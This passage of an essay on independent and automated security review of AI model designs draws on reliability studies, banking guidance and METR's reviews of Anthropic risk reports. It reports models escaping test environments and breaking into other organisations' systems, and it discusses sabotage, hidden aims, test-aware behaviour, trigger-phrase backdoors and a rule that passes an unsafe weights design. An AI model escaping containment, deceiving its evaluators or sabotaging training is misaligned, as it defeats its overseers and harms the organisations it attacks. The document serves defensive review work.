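An honest second reviewer adds nothing if she misses exactly what the designers missed. The best-known evidence on shared mistakes comes from programs rather than reviewers. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) traces N-version programming back to 1978. In this method, several programmers separately write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. This protects against mistakes only if the programmers make different ones.

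Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from a specification that had been debugged in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the resulting 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference version.

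Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program.

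The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Work with flaws like these looks correct to anyone who shares the mistaken belief. Overconfidence does not seem to have been the cause, since most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated.

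Different training didn't prevent the overlap either. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault occurred at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

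Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result may not hold for other applications. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. The result shows that extra versions of a program are less reliable than a calculation assuming independent failures would predict, not that they are useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that for software on which lives depend, no feasible experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

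The size of the effect could vary a lot among reviewers, but the experiment weakens the strong form of the third premise. Two people miss different things, but their oversights overlap more than one would expect if they were unrelated.

### How much a second reviewer adds

A short formula shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the designers miss a given flaw, and q the probability that the reviewer misses it. Let r be the correlation between the two kinds of miss: 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the designers and the reviewer always miss the same flaws. Then:

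P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term, pq, is the probability that both miss the flaw if their oversights are unrelated. The second term adds the effect of correlation between their oversights. It follows from the definition of correlation, which is P(both miss) − pq divided by the product of the standard deviations for each one's misses, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)).

Suppose that the designers and the reviewer each miss 30% of flaws. Out of 100 flaws, the designers leave 30 for the reviewer to catch:

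| Correlation r | Both miss | Flaws the reviewer catches, of the 30 the designers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | about 16 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | about 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 |

At r = 0.5 the reviewer is still worth having, since she removes about a third of the flaws that would otherwise get through. But between 19 and 20 flaws would survive, compared with the 9 that someone who assumed independence would expect.

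Nobody seems to have measured the correlation r for people who review the design of AI models. For programs, it can be calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts, and it varies widely between pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on 936, including all 323. Their correlation is about 0.59. But of the 90 pairs of programs from different universities in which both programs failed at least once, 54 had no failures in common. If reviewers vary in the same way, a company gains more by choosing a reviewer who thinks differently from the designers than by choosing one at random from another team.

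Two people's misses would be correlated even if they shared no training, employer or assumptions, because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. For example, if half of all flaws are easy and anyone misses 10% of them, and half are hard and anyone misses 50% of them, then each person misses 30% overall. But 1% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones would get past both people, which is 13% of all flaws, compared with 9% if their misses were uncorrelated. That is a correlation of about 0.19. Only a reviewer who finds the hard flaws easier than the designers do, for example because she has spent years attacking storage systems, can reduce this part of the correlation.

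*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* found that changing the number of reviewers or teams had no significant effect on how well inspections detected defects. The researchers observed 88 inspections by teams of one, two or four people, drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces of code went to one team and others to two. The reviewers may have found many of the same defects, or the gain from adding more may have been too small to detect. Every inspection had at least one reviewer from the pool rather than relying on the author alone, so the results don't undermine the case for a first independent reviewer. They do suggest that a company with one good reviewer on a design should be cautious about adding three more.

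### If designers take less care

The formula treats the designers' miss rate as fixed, but it might rise if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. Suppose r is 0.5, the reviewer misses 30% of flaws, and the designers relax and miss 50% instead of 30%. The share that both miss rises from 19.5% to about 26.5%. Careful designers with no reviewer would miss 30%, so most of the benefit of adding a reviewer is lost. If the designers missed 60%, almost all of it would be lost.

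Once auditors in Gujarat began to report more accurately, the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Plants had good reason to respond, since the regulator could and did cut off their electricity or water for serious violations.

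This suggests that what happens to the designers after a finding matters more than whether they expect a review. If a reviewer quietly repairs each flaw, the designers may well become less careful. If they have to correct the flaws themselves, as in NIST's examples for the design review, and a pattern of serious findings affects how managers see their work, they have a reason to be careful. But designers who expect punishment for every finding have a reason to hide the awkward parts of the design from the reviewer. One sensible arrangement is to require the designers to finish and record their own review first, so that their manager can see which flaws they should have caught.

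### If the reviewer lacks context

Designers often object that an outsider doesn't understand the system well enough to criticize it, and there is evidence for this. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that defects are more likely to appear after release when a change's reviewers had less reviewing experience and knew the project less well. These are correlations, and they may arise because teams send their messiest changes to whoever is free. But *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* cites experimental work in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, while changes to the review process had a negligible effect.

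In the *PLOS/Mozilla Scientific Code Review Pilot* (2013), professional software developers reviewed research code written by scientists. The developers felt that their reviews were limited because they did not know the scientific field and had no two-way contact with the scientists. The scientists still valued the reviews, and both groups wanted to repeat the exercise. The pilot was small, with 11 developers and 4 code authors interviewed, so it is better evidence of how such reviews go wrong than of how many faults they find.

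An outsider can miss more flaws than a colleague and still be the better choice. Say the designers miss 30% of flaws. A close colleague also misses 30% but shares many of their assumptions, so the correlation (r) between their misses is 0.5, and together they miss 19.5%. An outsider who doesn't know the system well misses 50%, but r is only 0.1, so she and the designers together miss about 17.3%. If her misses were unrelated to theirs, she could miss up to 65% of flaws before the colleague became the better choice.

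The formula leaves out two disadvantages of an outsider's ignorance of the system. She will report some problems that aren't real, and the designers will have to spend time explaining why. She may also miss the most important flaws if they depend on undocumented details of the training cluster. Both are reasons to let her question the designers, which the developers in the PLOS/Mozilla pilot could not properly do. But she will also pick up some of the designers' assumptions in every conversation, which raises r.

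It is probably best for the reviewer to read the documents alone and write down her findings before meeting the designers to compare notes and ask questions. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978) gives this some support. In that experiment, 59 experienced professionals each used one of seven methods to look for errors in a small program. The best results, counting both errors found and cost, came from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped reviewers identify certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. The designers' notes are therefore also worth reading, once the reviewer has written down her own findings.

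### If the review delays release

The most practical objection is time, and some kinds of review do take a lot of it. In the experiment with 88 inspections, the experimenters varied, among other things, whether the author had to repair the defects from one inspection before a second team could start. Some arrangements of teams and repairs made inspections take much longer without making them significantly more effective. A company that sends a design through three reviewers one after another, with corrections after each, should expect a similar problem. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* adds that reviewers with longer queues tend to let through more changes that later prove defective, so having too few reviewers can harm quality as well as speed.

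A single review doesn't have to delay a release if it starts early. If a two-week review of the weight storage begins eight months before launch, the rest of the project continues in the meantime. If it begins in the week before launch, everyone has to wait for it, and if the reviewers find a serious weakness, the developer must either delay the release or knowingly launch with a weakness that would have been there even without the review.

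The design of an AI model keeps changing during training, so a reviewer who starts early needs to review later changes too, particularly any new connection to the weights. This usually takes less time than a full review, and the company can shorten it further by leaving minor changes to the designers.

A company that reviews many designs could test whether its independent reviewers are worth using. It could take an old design, plant thirty known flaws in a copy, and have several designers and several outsiders look for them separately. The lists of missed flaws would give estimates of p, q and r for each pair. These estimates would be rough, because thirty is a small number and flaws invented for a test may be easier to find than real ones. They would still be better than the figures used here, which are only illustrations.

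## What makes a reviewer qualified

NIST asks for a "qualified" person to review a model's design, but the AI profile gives no guidance on what that person should know. A qualified reviewer needs knowledge of the field, access to the design and the evidence behind it, enough time, and enough standing that someone has to answer her report. Even an expert can't judge a design she hasn't seen or has to read in an afternoon, and her report changes nothing if everyone can ignore it. Access, time and standing depend on the company, so the same person can be qualified for one review but not another.

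Suppose a developer plans to save a copy of its new model every few hours during training. Engineers call these copies checkpoints and use them to restart a run that has crashed. Under the design, the pipeline also sends each checkpoint to a second store, where the evaluation team can test it. Two people must approve any download from the main store, but nobody has to approve one from the second. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model, so a thief who could reach the second store would have no need to attack the main one. A review could fail to fix this in four ways:

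- **No knowledge:** the reviewer has spent her career on office networks. She takes checkpoints for temporary files and moves on.
- **No access:** she gets a summary, which states that two people must approve every download of the model. That is true of the main store, and the summary doesn't mention the second.
- **No time:** she has the full diagrams, sixty other documents and three days. She starts with the outer defences and never reaches the page on evaluation.
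- **No standing:** she finds the second store and reports it. The project lead replies that his team will look at it in the next version, and nobody above him reads the report.

The first three reviews produce a report with no serious findings, as would a good review of a sound design. A manager can't tell these reports apart unless the reviewer also records what she read, how long she had and what she felt unable to judge. Some organizations that test finished models already disclose such conditions. NPR reports that several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

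### Effective challenge

Bank regulators dealt with a similar problem in 2011. Banks rely on models in an older sense of the word: formulas that turn data into estimates, such as how many borrowers will default. A bad formula can cost a bank a lot of money, so the regulators wanted people other than its developers to look for its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" the guiding principle. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) Effective challenge means that objective, informed people identify a model's limitations and assumptions and get it changed where necessary. It has three supports:

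- **Incentives:** challengers have more reason to be critical if they are further from the model's development, and if the bank's pay and culture reward criticism.
- **Competence:** they need the technical knowledge to analyse the model, and should also know the business that uses it.
- **Influence:** they need explicit authority, stature within the bank and the backing of senior managers, or nobody will act on what they find.

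Incentives largely concern independence, competence corresponds to knowledge, and influence corresponds to standing. The definition leaves out access and time, perhaps because the people who check a bank's models usually work for the bank and can ask for the files.

To judge whether reviewers have influence, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for a pattern of actual cases in which a review led to an appropriate change. This is the most useful part of their guidance for an AI developer. An AI company could take its reviewers' last twenty serious findings and count how many changed a design. If only two did, the reviewers have little influence, whatever their job titles. The regulators also said that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. NIST's examples for task PW.2.1 contain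 nothing as firm.

The regulators allowed developers to do some of the checking, provided that an independent person reviews their work critically and does additional checks. The verdict cannot rest on the developers' work alone. The regulators also did not expect a model's users to make up for weak reviewers, because users are less likely to question a result that favors them. The same is largely true of a product manager who is waiting for a new AI model.

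The comparison with banking is limited because it is harder to tell from experience which security reviewers are competent. A bank can compare a financial model's forecasts with what later happened, so a reviewer who keeps approving bad models will probably be found out. A security reviewer who wrongly approves the storage for an AI model's weights may never learn of the mistake, because serious thefts are presumably rare and the company might not notice one.

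### What replaced the banking guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still has three conditions for it: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer mentions pay or culture.

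The regulators changed more in the section on validation, which is the banks' term for checking that a model performs as expected. In 2011 they wrote that the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in the verdict. They have now dropped that default and write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 guidance had already described independence as a means rather than an end in itself, to be judged by actions and outcomes. The Federal Reserve also accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before anyone has validated it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

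The new guidance isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore doesn't cover the models that leading AI companies build, even when a bank uses one.

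The FDA had made a similar change to its medical device rule about ten weeks earlier. The banking regulators have a point, because organizational separation doesn't guarantee a careful review, and a close colleague can do an excellent one. But an AI developer would do better to settle the reporting line first and judge the rigor as well, because rigor is harder to check than a reporting line and can be seen only after the review.

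### What a reviewer of an AI model has to know

The threats in the AI profile and the incidents of 2026 suggest three fields of knowledge:

- **Attacks on machine learning.** The reviewer should be able to judge whether somebody could plant material in the training data, alter the reward model, or steer the finished model through the content it reads. Otherwise she may approve a pipeline that takes in a public dataset without checking its origin.
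- **Infrastructure security.** She should be able to work out which people, programs and AI agents hold credentials, which machines can reach each other, and how staff request and approve wider permissions. Otherwise she may miss a test account that keeps its access to the weights after the test is over.
- **Training and test systems.** She should know what the pipeline saves and where, what behaviour the training rewards, and whether the test environments are really cut off from the outside. The unprotected checkpoint store belongs here.

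An experienced security engineer is most likely to lack the third qualification. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models reached the internet from misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A conventional reviewer might well treat test machines as low-risk because no customer depends on them.

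Reviewers cannot arrive with all the knowledge they need, because some of it exists only inside the company. When METR examined Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, it found a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Few people know all three fields well. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a team of evaluators cover the necessary expertise between them, drawn from several organizations if needed. A small developer could use two reviewers, one from security and one from machine learning. They should agree on who will check each part of the system that involves both fields, such as the checkpoint store. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has checked it.

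### The people who know the system built it

This conflicts with independence. The people who best understand how a company trains its newest model usually designed the training system, and few others have worked on anything similar. A company can ease the conflict in three ways.

The cheapest option is to rotate reviewers between teams, so that an engineer who works on data pipelines reviews the weight storage, and a storage engineer later reviews the pipelines. No secrets leave the company, and the reviewers already know its tools. But they probably share many of the designers' assumptions. They may also go easy on a design because its designers could later review their own work. A company can reduce the second problem by never letting two teams review each other.

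A mixed panel combines an insider who can explain the system with an outsider who has no part in it. The risk is that the outsider sees only what the insider thinks is worth showing. It helps if the outsider chooses which documents to read and makes the final judgment on anything the insider helped to build.

The last option is to give outsiders the same access as employees. They have no designs of their own to defend, and they can learn how the system works in practice. But this option takes the most time and exposes the most secrets. For most designs, rotation with a cooling-off period is probably enough. For the storage of a leading model's weights, where a mistake could be irreversible, a developer should use a mixed panel or an outsider with employee access.

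Outsiders can lose their independence too, if they work with a developer long enough or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest changing the evaluators between successive reviews and making them wait before they join a developer they have assessed. US law similarly makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. However, new evaluators have to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and there may not be enough of them. Charnock and colleagues oppose excluding everyone with past ties to an AI company, because so few people have the relevant expertise. They would rather have evaluators disclose such ties and manage the conflicts.

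### Embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues use the term "embedded assessment" for a review in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Their access should match that of the company's own staff who do similar risk assessments, or of its senior alignment researchers. (Alignment research is about making models act as people intend.)

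A reviewer with such access can test a safeguard on the live system instead of relying on its documentation. She can ask the engineers who run it how they actually use it, sit in on meetings, and follow up an unexpected answer the same day. She can also compare the documents with what the staff tell her. If she had reviewed the checkpoint design, talking to the evaluation team would probably have revealed the second store.

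Bringing outsiders in can also be safer than sending material out. A remote evaluator may need login details that somebody could steal. An evaluator on site can work on a company laptop in a locked room, with limits on what she can take home. But she will still overhear things outside her assignment, and employees may speak less freely around her or move sensitive discussions to channels she can't see.

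Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with a stated reason for any refusal |
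| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes; scheduled reviews only where continuous ones aren't yet feasible |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
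| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow rights for the developer to redact |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or the government | A named senior employee, then the board; later also the government if the company's own bodies fail to act |

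These recommendations cover every condition for a qualified reviewer except knowledge, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a matter of building evaluators' capacity. They argue for continuous access because AI companies change their internal systems too quickly for the results of a single visit to stay current. They acknowledge that long stays can weaken an evaluator's independence, and suggest that colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the evaluator's findings.

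The evidence so far comes from two engagements. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its monitoring of internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is encouraging, but the exercise didn't test how much the employee would have found from documents alone. Anthropic fixed one of the problems within 24 hours, though METR had no apparent authority to require it. METR's public report describes no formal process for what would have happened if Anthropic had declined.

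Reviewers can quickly run short of access and time, as happened in the second engagement. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had planned two days on site but needed six, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits. They could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information from the report except an agreed description of the scope and terms.

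The length of a review is hard to estimate before the reviewers understand the system, so an agreement could list the questions they have to answer and set a maximum length instead of a fixed end date. Outsiders may not be able to get such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

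An evaluator based permanently at a company could read the design for the next model's storage before anyone builds it, which someone who comes for three weeks after an incident can't do. Embedded assessments aren't design reviews, however. Charnock and colleagues focus on how companies use AI internally, and list protecting weights as a further use of these assessments that may need a trial first.

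### Two reviews of one Anthropic report

One of the best-documented reviews at an AI company covered a risk report that Anthropic published in October 2025. The models were already in use, so this wasn't a design review either, but it is useful here because insiders and outsiders reviewed the same document and Anthropic published both reviews.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models, mainly Claude Opus 4, would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. The exercise was practice for assessing more capable models. Anthropic stated in the report that nothing yet depended on it under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing model risks.

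The internal reviewers were Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Samuel Bowman, the report's first author, writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that this team had all the information the authors had. It checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

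METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew partly on unpublished material that Anthropic shared: the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's alignment, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. At METR's request, Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects and got answers in writing and on calls.

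One of those follow-up questions changed the report. Anthropic first said that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, and the report relied partly on people being able to read that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The authors revised several sections. The reviewer needed specialist knowledge to see that the first answer should be checked, although only Anthropic could check it.

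METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR interviewed only one person, who gave no sign of substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little evidence. METR also could not directly verify the estimates of how much more computing had gone into the model than into earlier ones. This kind of review works well when an honest company has made a mistake, but much less well when a company wants to mislead its reviewers.

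METR agreed with the overall conclusion but raised three significant issues in its final review:

- The model might have harmful aims without writing about them, so its written reasoning was weaker evidence than the authors thought.
- The authors were too confident that the model had not behaved better in tests because it recognized them as tests.
- They did not explain how they had judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. METR pointed out that this probably depends on the precautions the company takes.

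An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Bowman and colleagues had addressed many of the issues between the two versions, so the reviewers passed the bankers' test of influence. Bowman and colleagues also credit the drafting and the two reviews with changes to how Anthropic trains its models. They did not accept every concern, and thought more discussion and time could have settled some of the disagreements. METR's official review started on August 20, almost ten weeks before the last version it assessed, and still ended with open questions.

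METR received the internal team's draft shortly after starting its own review, so its reviewers could have picked up that team's view of which arguments mattered. The agreement between the two reviews would have been stronger evidence if METR's reviewers had read the draft last. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked METR's text for confidential information before publication, but made no changes.

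### Later risk reports

Anthropic repeated the arrangement in 2026 with a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews and an appendix on the differences. It promised to publish another if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinions. This addresses a problem that design reviewers also face, since authors may keep editing after the reviewer has signed. In the March review, METR (2026) recorded that it had seen a draft of the internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

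METR later reviewed one section of a broader Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reuses evidence from the Opus 4.6 review, including the answers to those questions. Reusing evidence saves a returning reviewer time, but it also carries over any wrong answers she accepted the first time.

In a separate pilot that began in February 2026, METR wrote the risk report itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also answered a detailed questionnaire and could not veto publication. However, METR removed some supporting context from the public version and did not mark each removal.

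## What automated checks can and cannot establish

Under Task PW.2.1, automated processes should review a model's design alongside the human reviewer. An automated check runs a test and returns a pass, a fail or a warning. It can run on every change to the design and check the thousandth storage account exactly as it checked the first, which no person can do. But a pass means only that the design met the test somebody wrote, and tests vary widely in what they establish.

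### What each kind of check decides

Rule-based checks compare a design with written policy. They need a machine-readable design, such as a configuration file that lists every account, connection and setting. A rule might require encryption wherever the model weights are stored, or forbid any route from the test machines to the internet. The result is reliable if the file is accurate and the policy is precise enough to turn into code.

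Some threat-modelling tools also work by rules. An engineer draws a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves between users, programs and stores, and the tool suggests preset threats. According to *ThreatForest* (2026), the tool chooses them by the type of each element and by whether data crosses a trust boundary, a line between parts of the system that don't fully trust each other. The presets follow STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than one should have). For a data store, the presets include information disclosure. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) points out that methods like this still take a lot of manual effort and expertise, because somebody has to describe the system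 in enough detail. The tool can't suggest threats to a store that the diagram leaves out.

Integrity checks show whether data or weights are the ones someone approved. The person who approves a file signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that the signature is genuine and the file hasn't changed. Booth and colleagues recommend signatures for changes to a model as well as for the model itself. They also ask developers to verify the integrity and origin of anything acquired from outside, including ready-made models and reward models, before using it. A valid signature doesn't show that the signer examined the file first. If nobody knows where some training data came from, a tool can only report that its origin is unknown.

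Scanners search model files for malicious content. Some file formats can hold program instructions as well as weights, and a computer may run those instructions when someone loads the model. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning acquired models before use, and suggest that developers consider safer file formats. They also recommend scanning all models for backdoors, which is much harder. For example, an attacker might train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. This behavior would be spread across the weights, with no suspicious instruction for a scanner to match, so a clean scan would not rule out backdoors that the scanner cannot recognize.

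Signatures and scans apply to files, most of which don't exist yet at the design stage. A tool can still check whether the design includes signature and scanning steps in the right order. If the pipeline loads an outside model at step three and scans it at step four, any malicious code in the model will have run before the scan.

Language models can work from ordinary documents that no fixed rule could interpret. A developer can give one a description of the architecture and ask for a threat model or a list of weaknesses. It may find contradictions, such as a paragraph that contradicts a diagram many pages earlier. It may also report a weakness that does not exist, miss an obvious one, or give a different answer when asked again. A person therefore has to check its suggestions, and if it finds nothing wrong, that is much weaker evidence than passing a rule-based check.

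### A rule that passes an unsafe design

A security team might turn the AI profile's advice to permit only indirect access to the weights into the following requirement: "No person may read a store that holds model weights." In pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, the rule could look like this:

```
failures = empty list
for each store in the design:
    if store is marked "holds weights":
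        for each permission on store:
            if permission is "read" and its holder is a person:
                add (store, holder) to failures
if failures is empty: PASS
otherwise: FAIL and print failures
```

In Design A, one evaluation engineer can read the store because she copies each new model to the test machines. Design A fails the rule, which prints her name. The designers then move her permission to a new evaluation service, a program that fetches the model and tests it, and the resulting Design B passes.

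All forty members of the evaluation team need to run tests, so the designers let each of them submit code to the service. The service runs whatever they submit with its own permission to read the store, so any of them could submit a few lines that copy the weights to another machine.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| People with permission to read the store | 1 | 0 |
| People who can run their own code on a program that reads the store | 0 | 40 |
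| Result of the rule | Fail | Pass |
| People who could copy the weights alone | 1 | 40 |

The rule worked as written, but the requirement was incomplete. Its author was thinking of people who open files and assumed that a service would return only test results. The designers' correction changed the result from fail to pass, even though it made the design worse. The requirement doesn't cover AI agents either, so an agent with its own account could read the store without breaking the rule. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) warns more generally that people have to examine complex policies for contradictions and implicit assumptions that automated tools may miss.

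A reviewer who asked what the requirement was supposed to prevent would have a good chance of finding the hole. The security team could then forbid any person or AI agent to be able to copy weights out of a store, directly or through a program that runs their code. The new rule has to follow chains of access:

```
can_copy(holder, store) is true if
    holder has permission to read store
    or holder can run code on some program P
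       and can_copy(P, store) is true
```

When the tool applies this test to every person, Design B fails forty times. The test also finds longer chains that a person reading diagrams could easily miss, such as one through a scheduling program that can run code on the evaluation service. A person had to notice the problem first, but the tool can now check every later design for it.

The new rule checks only stores that someone has marked as holding weights, so it would miss a checkpoint store that nobody marked. It also checks the design file, not the running system, so the file will still pass after an administrator opens a connection by hand. Another tool can compare the file with the running system, but a person has to decide what counts as weights.

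Stricter checks might reject many valid answers or hold them for human review. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* reports that ARC, a cautious checker, had a recall of only 15.6%. RefChecker, a more lenient tool, reached 87.6% recall, but its soundness was lower, at 84.4%, which makes it less suitable where a false approval does more harm than a false rejection. For decisions about access to a leading model's weights, a cautious checker is preferable if the company has enough reviewers to handle the rejections.

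Fixed tests of finished models are incomplete in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured but that appeared during limited internal use of a model.

### How much of the work to automate

In a note to task PO.3.1, on choosing tools, Booth and colleagues write that automated toolchains will ideally perform "the vast majority of the work" of securing AI model development. They recommend automation partly because it reduces human effort at the scale that AI models often involve. They also recommend checking the security of the toolchain itself as often as the risk warrants, which matters because an attacker who can edit its rules can make any design pass.

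The note is compatible with human review under PW.2.1 if "the vast majority" refers to the amount of work. A tool might check 10,000 permissions overnight, while a person spends two days on the threat model.

Under task PO.4.1, developers should consider requiring human approval for security checks beyond a risk-based threshold, but Booth and colleagues don't say where to set it. A company could have its tool calculate a risk score for each change and send high scores to a person. But if the tool overlooks a risk, it will also score that risk low, and nobody will see it. Basing the threshold on simple facts is safer. For example, the company could require a person to approve any change that gives a new employee, program, machine or AI agent a route to the weights, however harmless the change looks. Design B would have needed approval under this rule because the evaluation service was new.

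Meta's plan to automate product reviews shows why it matters who decides when a person should review a case. These reviews cover privacy and harm to users, not the security of model designs. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. The team must then verify that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, including some that involve new risks, but according to the documents it is up to the product team to request a human review.

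Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny to create higher risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation, which she thought could reduce duplicated work if people kept it in check.

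Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents, however, showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In a discussion reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations." He said that AI was not making risk decisions at Meta, and that a system applied rules people had written in advance. Any issue that the system flagged, or that the rules didn't cover, would go to a person, he said.

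Sherman's distinction between AI and human-written rules doesn't fully answer the criticism, because both kinds of system start from the product team's answers. A team that doesn't recognize a risk won't describe it, so the system has nothing to flag. Meta's audits could catch such cases if the auditors examined the product as well as the questionnaire, but neither account reports the audits' results. An AI developer can reduce the problem by not relying on the design team to say whether its design needs a human reviewer.

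### Language models as design reviewers

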